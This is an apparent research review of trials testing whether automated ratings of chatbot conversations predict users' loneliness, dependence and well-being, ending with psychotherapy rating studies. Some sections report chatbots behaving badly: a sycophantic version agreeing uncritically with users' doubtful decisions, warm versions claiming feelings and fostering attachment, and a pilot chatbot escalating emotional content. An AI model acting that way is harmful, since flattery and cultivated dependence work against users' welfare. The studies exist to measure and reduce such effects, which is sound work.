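Of the people recruited, 981 (39%) met the criteria for completing the study. They had to fill in all the main surveys, miss no more than three daily surveys in a row, and hold at least ten conversations in their assigned modality. The nine groups were similar in size, with 109 people on average and 99 in the smallest.

Groups of similar size may still contain different kinds of people. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but dropout can undo this. If lonely people found the neutral voice cold and left, for example, those who remained in that group would be less lonely on average, even if the voice had no effect on loneliness.

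The 981 people held 31,857 conversations, about 32 each, and socialized slightly less at the end than at the start. Because every group had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether any version of ChatGPT was better or worse than no chatbot. Phang and colleagues say they would add a group without a chatbot if they ran the study again.

The classifiers detected differences between the conditions. People with personal prompts triggered more flags than the others, as one would expect. The engaging voice's messages triggered more flags than the neutral voice's, but the people who talked to it did not clearly respond with more emotion. The modalities also overlapped, since people assigned a voice could still type.

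### Heavier use and worse scores

Most participants used the chatbot for little more than the required five minutes a day, but a few used it far more. The heaviest-using tenth had significant decreases in socialization and increases in dependence and problematic use. Phang and colleagues published three correlations involving socialization, which they measured with the Lubben scale of close friends and relatives.

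| Measures compared | r | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Starting socialization and time with the chatbot | −0.09 | 0.8% |
| Time with the chatbot and change in socialization | −0.22 | 4.7% |
| Starting socialization and change in socialization | −0.07 | 0.5% |

The middle row has the strongest result. With 981 people, the true correlation probably lies between −0.28 and −0.16, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The correlation still leaves more than 95% of the variation unexplained.

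People with fewer close ties at the start used the chatbot more, and people who used it more tended to lose ties, yet people with fewer ties at the start tended to gain them. Phang and colleagues suggest that the last result may be regression to the mean. The sizes of the correlations support this. If starting socialization affected the change in socialization only through time with the chatbot, the last correlation would be −0.09 × −0.22, or about +0.02. Even a little regression to the mean would outweigh an effect that small.

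The link between heavy use and worse outcomes held up when the researchers revised their analysis. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the revised paper on the trial, reports that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. People who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, also scored higher on dependence and problematic use.

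These links don't show that heavy use caused the harm. The researchers assigned the modality and the topics, but participants chose how long to continue past the first five minutes, so a third factor could explain both the heavy use and the worse scores.

Heavy users and people who were lonelier before the trial also triggered the classifiers more often. A classifier that flags emotional cues would therefore tend to identify people who were already lonely or who chat a lot, and researchers can measure both without it. The trial data show the confounding by need described earlier. To show that the ratings add anything, a researcher would have to compare forecasts based on them with forecasts based on starting scores and minutes of use.

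### Why the advantage for voice disappeared

The trial's first results, from March 2025, adjusted for the time people spent with the chatbot. Both voice groups were significantly less lonely and less dependent than the text group, and reported less problematic use. The advantage shrank with heavier use, and people who used the neutral voice for longer did worse than text users on socialization and problematic use.

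In the October 2025 revision of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the experimental conditions on any of these outcomes. This applies to conversation type as well as voice, so the effects of personal topics on loneliness and dependence described earlier are no longer established either. The revised abstract gives no reason for the change, but the March analysis had a known weakness that could have produced an apparent advantage for voice where there was none.

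The weakness was the adjustment for time, which compares people who used the chatbot for equally long even though the modality can affect how long they use it. Phang and colleagues report that the engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the heaviest-using tenth of participants. A researcher who compares heavy voice users with heavy text users is therefore comparing different kinds of people.

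Suppose 200 people get text and 200 get voice. Half of each group are prone to loneliness and will have a loneliness score of 2.6 at the end, and the other half will score 2.0, whichever version they use. Voice therefore has no effect on loneliness, but it makes people talk for longer. With text, 60 of the prone people and 20 of the others become heavy users. With voice, 90 of the prone people and 60 of the others do.

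| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 80 people, 2.45 | 150 people, 2.36 |
| Light users | 120 people, 2.20 | 50 people, 2.12 |
| Everyone | 200 people, 2.30 | 200 people, 2.30 |

The bottom row correctly shows that voice makes no difference. Voice looks better by 0.09 points among heavy users and 0.08 among light users only because the comparison adjusts for use. Three-quarters of heavy text users were prone to loneliness, because few other people used text heavily. Voice drew many people who weren't prone to loneliness into heavy use, which lowered that group's average loneliness. It also left few prone people among the light users, which lowered their average too.

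The researchers' method of estimating time could have added to the problem. They counted the gap between two messages as time spent if it was under a minute, and otherwise counted 15 seconds. Phang and colleagues note that this can underestimate use by people who type, since someone may spend several minutes writing one long question. A text user may therefore have spent more real time than a voice user with the same estimated time. If heavier use goes with worse outcomes, that alone would make text look worse in this comparison.

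There is a further difficulty if the analysis lets the effect of voice vary with time, as the March results imply:

final loneliness = a + b × voice + c × minutes + d × voice × minutes

In this equation, b is the difference between voice and text for someone who spent zero minutes with the chatbot, unless the researchers first shift the scale so that zero means average use. Without that shift, b is not the effect of voice for anyone in the trial. Phang and colleagues' summary is confusing on this point because they write that voice users did better when controlling for usage time, and then that the difference "largely goes away when taking usage duration into account".

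A sound analysis compares the groups as randomly assigned and adjusts only for things measured before the trial, such as age or initial loneliness. That adjustment is hard to make for dependence and problematic use because their first scores already reflect a week of chatting.

### Comparing the three modalities

For the trial to test AI judges, its ratings should concern the quality of the chatbot's replies. EmoClassifiersV1 measures little of this, but the MIT researchers wrote 18 more classifiers that come closer. These label each chatbot message for prosocial behaviour, such as showing empathy or suggesting activities with other people, and for socially improper behaviour, such as failing to offer support or advising against professional help. Suggesting activities with other people resembles the criterion about friends in the rubric described earlier. However, each classifier covers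 one behaviour, and nobody combined the 18 into a verdict on welfare.

The blog Live in the Future gives the rates at which the chatbot showed empathy as 47% for text and 43% for the engaging voice. These figures need some caution because the blog misstates the number of participants in the trial. They fit the pattern Phang and colleagues found with the older classifiers, which flagged the text version's messages more often than either voice's.

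A developer who used the empathy rating as a stand-in for users' welfare would have favoured text over the engaging voice. In March 2025 this would have looked like a mistake, since the published analysis found that people who used either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. The ratings stayed the same, but the revised analysis found no reliable difference between voice and text, so it could not show whether the rating was right or wrong.

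The revised result is evidence against the claim that replies which sound more empathetic will make users noticeably better off within a month, but it is much weaker evidence about small effects. About 327 people used each modality. A trial with groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 SD, or 0.10 SD if starting scores predict final scores as closely as they did for loneliness here. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI assistants for two weeks lowered loneliness by about 0.10 SD. Switching from typing to talking for five minutes a day seems likely to have a smaller effect.

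A test across conditions also needs more than three of them. Ratings unrelated to outcomes would still put three modalities in the right order one time in six, and a correlation across three averages would have to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant. Using all nine combinations of modality and topic as conditions lowers that threshold to 0.67. But the nine had no detectable differences in outcome, so the differences between their averages would be mostly noise, and a low correlation would reveal little about the ratings.

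The comparison between the two voices is the most informative because they used the same speech technology and differed only in their personality instructions. Text differs from voice in many other ways. For instance, people can reread a typed reply, and a transcript of speech leaves out the chatbot's tone. Phang and colleagues found that the engaging voice produced significantly more affective cues than the neutral one. The revised paper found no significant differences in outcomes, including between these two voices. So the researchers changed what the ratings measure but detected no effect on users after four weeks.

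One explanation is that the cues matter little to how people fare. Another is that they matter only to the few people who use chatbots heavily for emotional reasons, whose results would be hidden in an average over everyone. Phang and colleagues favour studying such people directly. They also note that 28 days may be too short, and that people who have to discuss set topics with a voice they didn't choose may become less attached than they would at home.

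### Comparing the participants with one another

The trial's data could support a more powerful test, because each of the 981 participants has both rated conversations and questionnaire scores. Researchers could average each person's ratings and check whether the average predicts that person's loneliness at the end of the trial, after accounting for their loneliness at the start and their assigned condition.

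There is enough data to test automated ratings against users' outcomes. Even if the rating of a single conversation had a reliability of only 0.1 as a measure of what a person usually gets, the average over 32 conversations would have a reliability of 0.78 by the Spearman–Brown formula. With 981 people, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.09. They would need to choose their main rating and outcome in advance, because 18 ratings and four outcomes make 72 possible tests.

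Phang and colleagues did not publish this comparison for EmoClassifiersV1. They broke the flags down by modality, topic, time spent and people's scores at the start of the trial, but not by final scores or changes in scores. Their finding that lonelier people triggered more flags therefore relates loneliness at the start to later conversations, and does not show whether flags predict later loneliness. They also applied a larger set of 53 classifiers, EmoClassifiersV2, to the trial's conversations and reported those results by condition and time spent.

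Fang and colleagues used 18 ratings of prosocial and improper behaviour, and they write in the revised abstract that behaviour differed across the conditions. In it, they link worse outcomes to two individual characteristics, self-reported trust and attraction, but they mention no link there between the ratings and how individual participants fared.

A positive result could still be confounded by participants' needs. Random assignment helps only with differences in replies that the conditions caused. Within one condition, the chatbot may have shown more empathy to some participants because of what they told it.

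One question Phang and colleagues hope future work will address is whether anyone can find measures based on individual interactions or conversations "that can be correlated with longer-term impact on users".

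## Other studies that followed chatbot users for weeks or months

Several other groups have followed chatbot users over time, and some changed the chatbot's behaviour more sharply than the MIT trial did. Trials are most useful for testing a judge when the researchers kept the conversations and randomly assigned people to chatbots that behave differently. Trials that assign people to use a chatbot or go without one measure the overall effect of using a chatbot, but not whether one reply was better for the user than another.

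### Trials that changed how the chatbot behaves

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its users. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in one direction. They trained the vector on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a reply that seeks a relationship (for example, by joking or claiming to have feelings) with one that avoids it. Adding the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, made it warm and personal, and subtracting the vector made it cold and formal. Adding or subtracting half the vector had a weaker effect, so the researchers had five versions, from −1 (most distant) to +1 (warmest), with the unaltered model at 0.

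They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions. Each person talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether each person discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the distant versions on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. They found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout. Every week, participants also rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which is close to what emotional dependence usually means. Users of the warm versions reported 6 points more sadness. Sadness rose over the month in all groups, mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Users of the warm versions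 also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek out AI companionship in future.

None of this was reflected in users' measured emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general well-being into one score for emotional health and one for social health. After four weeks, users of the warm and distant versions differed by 0.00 SD on emotional health (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 SD on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). The data could therefore be used to test whether a judge predicts attachment, but they are of little use for testing whether it predicts loneliness.

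Comparing five versions of a chatbot is a harder test of a judge than comparing two. Suppose a rubric penalises a chatbot for presenting itself as a friend, so the judge scores each warmer version lower. The sadness ratings in the table are invented, but they follow the trial's pattern, in which attachment peaked at +0.5 and was lower at +1.

| Version | Judge's score | Sadness when the week's conversations end (0–100) |
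|---|---|---|
| −1 (most distant) | 5 | 35 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 37 |
| 0 | 3 | 40 |
| +0.5 | 2 | 45 |
| +1 (warmest) | 1 | 43 |

A developer who used the judge to choose between the two warmest versions would pick +0.5, the one that makes people more attached, even though the judge's scores correlate strongly with sadness (−0.92). Kirk and colleagues suggest that the warmest version put people off, as an almost human robot can. Developers are likely to face choices in this range. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the typical 2025 model scored 0.28 on the steering scale, and newer models tended to be warmer.

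The topic of conversation could also mislead a judge. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people who discussed policy. A judge that rewards empathy will tend to score the personal conversations higher, because they give the chatbot more to empathise with. Across the whole trial, higher scores would then be associated with slightly worse emotional health, even if the empathetic replies did no harm. Kirk and colleagues think the personal conversations were probably a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. Compared with people in a separate trial who had talked to the chatbot only once, those who discussed policy for a month improved and those who discussed personal matters stayed the same. However, people were not randomly assigned to the two trials, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

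Steering vectors also suit this kind of test because users can't easily talk the chatbot out of its assigned manner. The researchers simulated users who asked the chatbot halfway through a conversation to treat them like a close friend or to act more like a tool. Models given written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while models with a steering vector shifted by less than 0.25. However, the vectors in this check were stronger than those used in the trial. If lonely people can talk a chatbot into being warmer, their needs shape the replies they get even in a randomised trial, which would make comparisons between individuals unsound, though comparisons between whole groups would still be sound.

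Kirk and colleagues also counted the people who came to like the chatbot less while missing it more, a pattern they associate with dependence. They fitted one trend to each person's ratings of the chatbot and another to their weekly sadness. For 23% of participants, the ratings fell while sadness rose. They estimate that the warm versions produced one extra case for every 23 users, or roughly 25% of users against 21% with the distant versions. Among people who had both a warm chatbot and personal topics, there was an estimated one extra case for every 11 users compared with people who had neither. The count depends only on whether each trend went up or down, so it includes people whose feelings hardly changed.

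At the end, the researchers told everyone that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye to the chatbot. 44% did so, though it took extra time for no extra pay. The odds were twice as high as among people who had talked to the chatbot only once. A developer could use this choice as an outcome that doesn't depend on a questionnaire, but the share who said goodbye did not reliably differ between warm and distant versions. Many people said goodbye to the most distant version too, and they were much more likely to feel worse about the chatbot afterwards.

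### Agreeable chatbots and social satisfaction

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, varied how much a chatbot agreed with people by giving GPT-4o three different sets of instructions. The sycophantic version supported the user's views and reasoning. The neutral version offered several perspectives without taking a side, and the researchers used a second pass of the model to remove any leftover praise. The challenging version pointed out flaws in what the user had said. In the main trial, 1,364 American adults either talked to one of these versions 12 times over three weeks or did not talk to a chatbot. Those who did chose from 16 topics, which the researchers had designed around doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where agreement could do harm.

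People who used the sycophantic version felt more understood by it, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. They were also less satisfied with their social interactions in real life, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 SD. They spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot changed what people compared their friends and family with. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group that gap was 0.13 points, and the researchers attribute about 41% of the difference in satisfaction to the smaller gap.

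The sycophantic and neutral groups did not reliably differ in how understood they felt by other people, in intellectual humility or in emotional well-being. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, though the researchers had registered it in advance. People without a chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys, so there is no comparison with them for outcomes that the researchers tracked weekly, including satisfaction. The sycophantic version may therefore have lowered satisfaction, or the neutral one may have raised it.

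Choosing by user approval would have favoured the sycophantic version. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one when asked which they would most like to keep talking to. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. A welfare judge whose rubric penalises uncritical agreement would probably have given this version the lowest score. The satisfaction result would support that verdict, but the results for humility and emotional well-being would not.

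Ibrahim and colleagues ran an AI judge on a sample of the trial's conversations to confirm that each version of the chatbot behaved as instructed, not to test the judge. They have put their data and analysis code online, as have Kirk and colleagues. Public datasets of this kind don't always include the conversations, since people may have discussed their health or their marriages.

### How strong a link these trials could show

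Even a perfect judge would show only a weak link in these trials, because the chatbots had small effects. When two groups of equal size differ by d standard deviations on an outcome, the correlation between group and outcome is:

r = d / √(d² + 4)

The difference of 0.20 SD in social satisfaction corresponds to a correlation of 0.10, so even if a judge perfectly distinguished sycophantic conversations from neutral ones, its scores would account for only 1% of the variation in satisfaction. A study needs about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, and the two groups had about 680 in total. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmth probably changed emotional health by no more than 0.05 SD, which gives a correlation of at most 0.025. Detecting that would take more than 12,000 people. Adjusting for people's starting scores would reduce the number of people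 needed in both cases.

A judge might do better than this by detecting differences between conversations with the same version, since two people using a sycophantic chatbot don't get identical replies. But those differences depend partly on what each person wrote, so confounding by need is a problem again. If a judge's scores correlated at 0.30 with satisfaction in this trial, most of the link would have to come from something other than the version people got. A developer should want to know what that was before trusting the judge.

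### Advice that people followed

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for the UK AI Security Institute that comes closest of all these trials to comparing automated ratings with later outcomes. The researchers had 2,302 British residents talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes and surveyed them again two to three weeks later. About 95% answered the second survey. Most participants chose to talk about health, careers or relationships and got one of eight versions of the chatbot. The versions differed in whether the instructions stressed safety, whether they called for practical steps, and whether the chatbot had the person's details and questionnaire answers. A ninth group talked about hobbies. Because that group also used a chatbot, the trial can't show what happens to people who don't use one.

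At the second survey, 75.6% of people in the eight advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. The advice groups' well-being dipped straight after the conversations, but by the second survey it was no different from the hobby group's. People whose chatbot had personal details about them followed its advice more often (77.7% against 73.6%) and reported higher well-being at the second survey than people whose chatbot had none.

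Luettgau and colleagues ran several AI judges on the transcripts. One measured how many practical suggestions the chatbot made relative to the length of the conversation, and people were more likely to follow the advice when this number was high. So an automated rating was associated with something users reported weeks later. But the rating did not measure whether the suggestions were good, and people can follow bad advice. Other judges rated the stakes of the suggested action by how consequential, reversible and time-consuming it was. These ratings did not reliably predict whether people followed the advice.

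The link between suggestions and later behaviour also seemed to depend on whether the chatbot had personal details about the user. Without them, users tended to follow more advice when the chatbot made more suggestions, but with them, the pattern pointed the other way. Neither pattern was clear on its own, but the difference between them was clear (0.22, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.41). A developer who validated a rating on a chatbot without memory would have to check it again after adding memory.

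The judge that came closest to giving a welfare verdict rated how harmful replies were. Clinicians, occupational coaches and relationship counsellors wrote its rubrics and graded example replies from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (severely harmful), and the researchers trained a small language model to reproduce the grades. It gave the correct grade 70% of the time. A second version only sorted replies into safe and harmful, and was correct 96% of the time. For that version, the researchers counted grades 0 and 1 as safe and grades 3 and 4 as harmful, leaving out grade 2, where a judge is most likely to be wrong.

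Nobody can check the harm judge's verdicts against what happened to users, because the system replaced each flagged reply with a new one before the participant saw anything. The researchers estimate that without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. Even if those replies had been sent, 22 people would have been far too few to show whether the judge was right about them.

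### What the chatbot knows about the user

Participants' safety also limited a test at Google DeepMind. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) ran a two-day pilot with 119 people for *Tailored to you* and noticed that their chatbot sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation. Before the main trial, they rewrote its instructions to stop this. That was the right thing to do, but it left the main trial with fewer of the replies that a welfare judge ought to catch.

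In the main trial, 992 people talked to the chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version started afresh each day, another had summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and a third had a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a long survey. People's views of how competent and useful the chatbot was, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly because they kept talking to it, whichever version they had. The personalised versions made some difference to what people disclosed and how receptive they were to advice.

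If users in every group feel closer to the chatbot by Friday, a judge's higher score for one version can't explain the change. A judge would also need the summary or profile that the chatbot was working from. Suppose a woman mentions on Tuesday that her brother drinks, and on Thursday the chatbot suggests meeting him for breakfast instead of dinner. A judge given only Thursday's transcript may mark down the suggestion as odd.

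Akbulut and colleagues measured attitudes such as closeness, comfort with seeking advice, and regret about disclosing information. These attitudes are relevant to dependence, but five days is too short to show whether they affect how people's lives go. The other trials suggest that early results can mislead in either direction. Kirk and colleagues found that the warm versions improved people's mood straight after each conversation but not their emotional health after a month. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people felt worse straight after getting advice, but this had passed by the follow-up survey. A developer who tested a judge against mood at the end of the chat would have favoured the warm chatbot in one trial and the hobby chat in the other, and the later surveys would have supported neither choice.

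### Trials that changed whether people used a chatbot

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of use itself by having people give up AI assistants for two weeks. Participants became less lonely, and their general psychological well-being did not reliably change. The effect on loneliness was small, but the participants did not generally turn to chatbots for company. Most of them (84.4%) said they used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and personal subjects such as relationships made up only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected.

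Zhao and colleagues enforced the break with a browser extension that blocked 36 AI websites and checked for new ChatGPT messages sent from any device. Of the people who finished the main surveys, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group kept to their assignment. The two-week group reported more contact with people in person (0.18 SD) and more social support (0.10 SD), but didn't spend reliably more or less time working. Some wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or gone to colleagues for ideas. In 7.7% of the written answers, people said they had turned to others for help or company they would otherwise have got from AI, and in 42.3% they reported little or no change in their social lives.

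Zhao and colleagues call this displacement, meaning that the chatbot replaces contact with other people even when nobody uses it for company. Suppose Daniel wants to make his grandmother's lentil soup. He asks ChatGPT and gets a clear recipe, which a judge scores 5. Without the chatbot he would have phoned his grandmother, and they would have ended up talking about his new job. He misses that call whether the recipe is good or bad, so comparing a good recipe with a bad one won't show that loss. A good recipe may even do more harm, since Daniel will probably ask the chatbot again next time.

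Scoring a single reply cannot detect this, because the loss comes from asking the chatbot at all. A developer could add a criterion that rewards suggesting a call to a relative, but a chatbot that did this for every recipe would soon annoy people, and Daniel might not call anyway. To detect displacement, researchers have to track what people do over weeks, including what they no longer ask each other. Counting minutes of use may not be enough, because in this experiment people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from the break, but people who spent more time on it each day did not.

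More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), perhaps because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for keeping to the break and the one-day group only $5.71. The researchers got similar estimates with a method that adjusts for the difference in dropout. They recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who depend on it most. Their evidence that more socializing caused the drop in loneliness comes from an exploratory analysis, in which time spent socializing and satisfaction with social contact after one week each accounted for part of the difference in loneliness at the end. But the researchers did not assign anyone to socialize more.

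Other trials compare a chatbot with a person or with no companion at all. Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a random human peer reduces loneliness more over time than a highly supportive chatbot. According to De Freitas's 2026 review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, people who texted a randomly assigned peer every day had a larger drop in loneliness than people who texted the chatbot. De Freitas points out that the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The meeting, or a lack of memory in the chatbot, could have given the peers an advantage.

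This result could be used to test an AI judge. A judge whose rubric rewards supportive replies would probably score a highly supportive chatbot above a stranger, who may be distracted or slow to answer, and so wrongly predict that the chatbot would help people more. The judge might be right that the chatbot's messages were kinder and still miss what people gain from a peer, such as the chance of meeting that person's friends, which De Freitas mentions as a possible benefit.

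Companion chatbots seem to help in the short term. De Freitas and his co-authors found in earlier experiments that talking to one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger, and more than watching YouTube videos. Over a week of use, people felt this relief each day but did not become steadily less lonely. De Freitas also describes a six-week study of college students, in which those given a wellness-oriented companion app improved in well-being and felt more connected to their university than those not given it. Many students feel isolated in their first months, so an app that directs them toward campus life may help in a way that a general chatbot would not.

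Guingrich and Graziano's 2025 trial of chatbot use followed 183 participants for 21 days. If they were split into two equal groups, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.41 SD. That is about four times the 0.10 SD fall in loneliness in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. A small trial that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence against effects of the size that the larger trials report.

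### Studies without random assignment

Observational studies can follow people for much longer than experiments can. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 439 Character.AI users a second time and found that 108 had stopped using the platform. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to continue, and they later used chatbots more for companionship and told the chatbots more about themselves. Those who relied on chatbots socially at the second survey tended to report lower well-being.

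Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this link to reduced contact with other people. In their model, someone whose chatbot use was 1 SD more intensive at the second survey spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person, and someone who spent 1 SD less time with others had well-being about 0.14 SD lower. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of chatbot use on well-being of about −0.02 SD. After the researchers accounted for time with others, they found no reliable link between chatbot use and well-being. The pattern fits the displacement that Zhao and colleagues found, although people in Zhang's study may also have used chatbots more because they already had less company. The study relied on surveys, so it has no chatbot replies for a judge to score. The closest data are people's own descriptions of their relationship with the chatbot, which the researchers sorted with GPT-5-mini.

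Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that Folk and Dunn followed adults from four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Loneliness predicted that people would later turn to chatbots for companionship, and turning to them for companionship predicted more loneliness later. Suppose a man's flatmate moves out in March, he starts talking to a chatbot in April, and by June he is even lonelier. A judge that scored his April conversations poorly would appear to have predicted his loneliness in June. But those conversations were partly about the flatmate's departure, which could explain his loneliness in June even if the chatbot had no effect.

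The researchers who followed the Character.AI users also have the largest set of real conversations matched to well-being questionnaires. Their paper, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Of the 1,131 Character.AI users who answered the survey, 244 donated their complete chat transcripts, according to Stanford University (2026). An earlier version of the paper, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), reports 413,509 donated messages in 4,363 sessions, or about 1,700 messages per donor. ICT&Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) gives a total of nearly 465,000 for the published version.

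The researchers used language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3-70B, to analyse how people engaged with the chatbots, and compared the results with scores on items from the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving. So there are both automated ratings of real conversations and well-being scores for the same people. ICT&Health reports that for some users, especially those with few social ties, AI companions may reinforce loneliness instead of relieving it.

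The study still doesn't test prediction. People described their well-being only once, so it can link past conversations to present well-being but can't show which came first. The language models classified what people did with chatbots, such as seeking companionship, but did not judge whether replies served the user. The donors were the 22% willing to hand over private chats, and they may differ from those who refused. A smaller problem is that people had to choose a single main purpose for using chatbots in the survey. In their follow-up survey, the same researchers let people rate each purpose separately, since many had described several at once.

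If some of the 244 donors were also among the people who answered again a year later, their transcripts would come before a measured outcome. But if 22% of the 439 had donated, the sample would be only about 95 people, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.28. That is nearly three times the strongest correlation a perfect judge could show in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues.

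### The studies compared

The table sets out the main studies and what each could contribute to a test.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Conversations kept | Outcomes | Duration | Usable for testing a judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth in five steps, topic, memory | Yes | Attachment, emotional and social health | 4 weeks | Yes, for attachment |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreement with the user | Yes | Social satisfaction, preference for AI advice | 3 weeks | Yes, for social satisfaction |
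| Luettgau and colleagues | Kind of advice, or a chat about hobbies | Yes | Advice followed, well-being | One chat, survey 2–3 weeks later | Partly, since users never saw the replies flagged as harmful |
| Akbulut and colleagues | What the chatbot knew about the user | Yes | Closeness, disclosure, attitudes to advice | 5 days | Partly, but too short for welfare |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | Some, from before the break | Loneliness, social contact, well-being | 2 weeks, survey 2 weeks later | No, because the replies did not vary |
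| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing | No | Well-being, time with other people | About 12 months | No |
| *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* | Nothing | Yes, from 244 users | Well-being | One survey | Only for links with well-being at the time |

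## What psychotherapy research found when it compared session ratings with patient outcomes

Psychotherapy researchers have been comparing ratings of conversations with later outcomes for more than forty years. In a typical study, trained raters score recorded therapy sessions on a written scale, much as an AI judge does with a rubric, and patients report their symptoms at the end of treatment.

Researchers in this field mostly study adherence, competence and the alliance. Suppose Nadia sees a therapist about panic attacks, and the treatment manual prescribes practice journeys on the underground. Adherence is how far the therapist uses the methods in the manual, so a session spent talking about Nadia's sister would score low. Competence is how skilfully the therapist uses them, for example by picking a first journey that Nadia can manage. The alliance is the working relationship between therapist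 and client. Edward Bordin's widely used definition divides it into agreement on the goals of therapy, agreement on the tasks, and a bond between the two people.

### Ratings of technique

Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, pooled 36 studies. The average correlation with patients' outcomes was 0.02 for adherence (32 findings) and 0.07 for competence (17 findings). Neither differed reliably from zero. The findings varied more than chance would explain, so technique could still matter in some treatments. Competence predicted outcomes better in studies of depression and in studies that did not control for the alliance between therapist and patient. Raters may see therapists who get on well with their patients as more competent, in which case some of the correlation between competence and outcomes comes from the relationship.

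*Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) updated the analysis with 62 studies, using only scores that experts or trained raters had given from recordings or transcripts. Adherence again had no reliable link with outcomes, but competence did. Its correlation with outcomes was 0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation.

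The competence result depends on whether researchers account for differences between therapists. If five therapists see twenty patients each, there are a hundred patients but only five therapists to compare, and one of the five may get good results simply because patients like her. In studies that allowed for these differences, the correlation for competence was only 0.03. That figure comes from 517 patients, and its confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.21, which doesn't rule out the higher correlation.

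| Rating | Source | Samples or findings | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Webb and colleagues | 32 | 0.02 |
| Adherence | Power and colleagues | 37 | 0.06 |
| Competence | Webb and colleagues | 17 | 0.07 |
| Competence | Power and colleagues | 32 | 0.17 |
| Competence, allowing for differences between therapists | Power and colleagues | 7 | 0.03 |

A broader rating called integrity, which combines adherence and competence with how distinct the treatment is from other kinds, was somewhat more strongly related to patient outcomes (0.15 and 0.23 in the two types of analysis). Those figures come from only seven samples, and the studies defined integrity in different ways.

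HCPLive's *Study Finds No Link Between Therapist CBT Skill and Patient Outcomes* reports a more recent negative result, from 23 therapists and 85 patients in routine psychiatric care. CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on patients' thoughts and habits. A study of 85 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.30, so it would probably have missed one of 0.17. The samples that Power and colleagues pooled averaged 90 patients, which is also too few to reliably detect a correlation that small.

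### Why these ratings predicted so little

Study design may be part of the explanation. In clinical trials, researchers train and monitor the therapists, who then all deliver much the same treatment. Suppose competence correlates at 0.20 with outcomes among therapists in general. If training halves the spread of competence scores, the correlation falls to about 0.10, even though competence matters as much as before. A test on a single version of a chatbot could have the same problem, because one model with one set of instructions may give replies of fairly even quality.

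Raters also scored only about a third of the sessions in the studies that Power and colleagues reviewed. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* explains that raters need several sessions to assess competence reliably, because patients influence how a therapist behaves.

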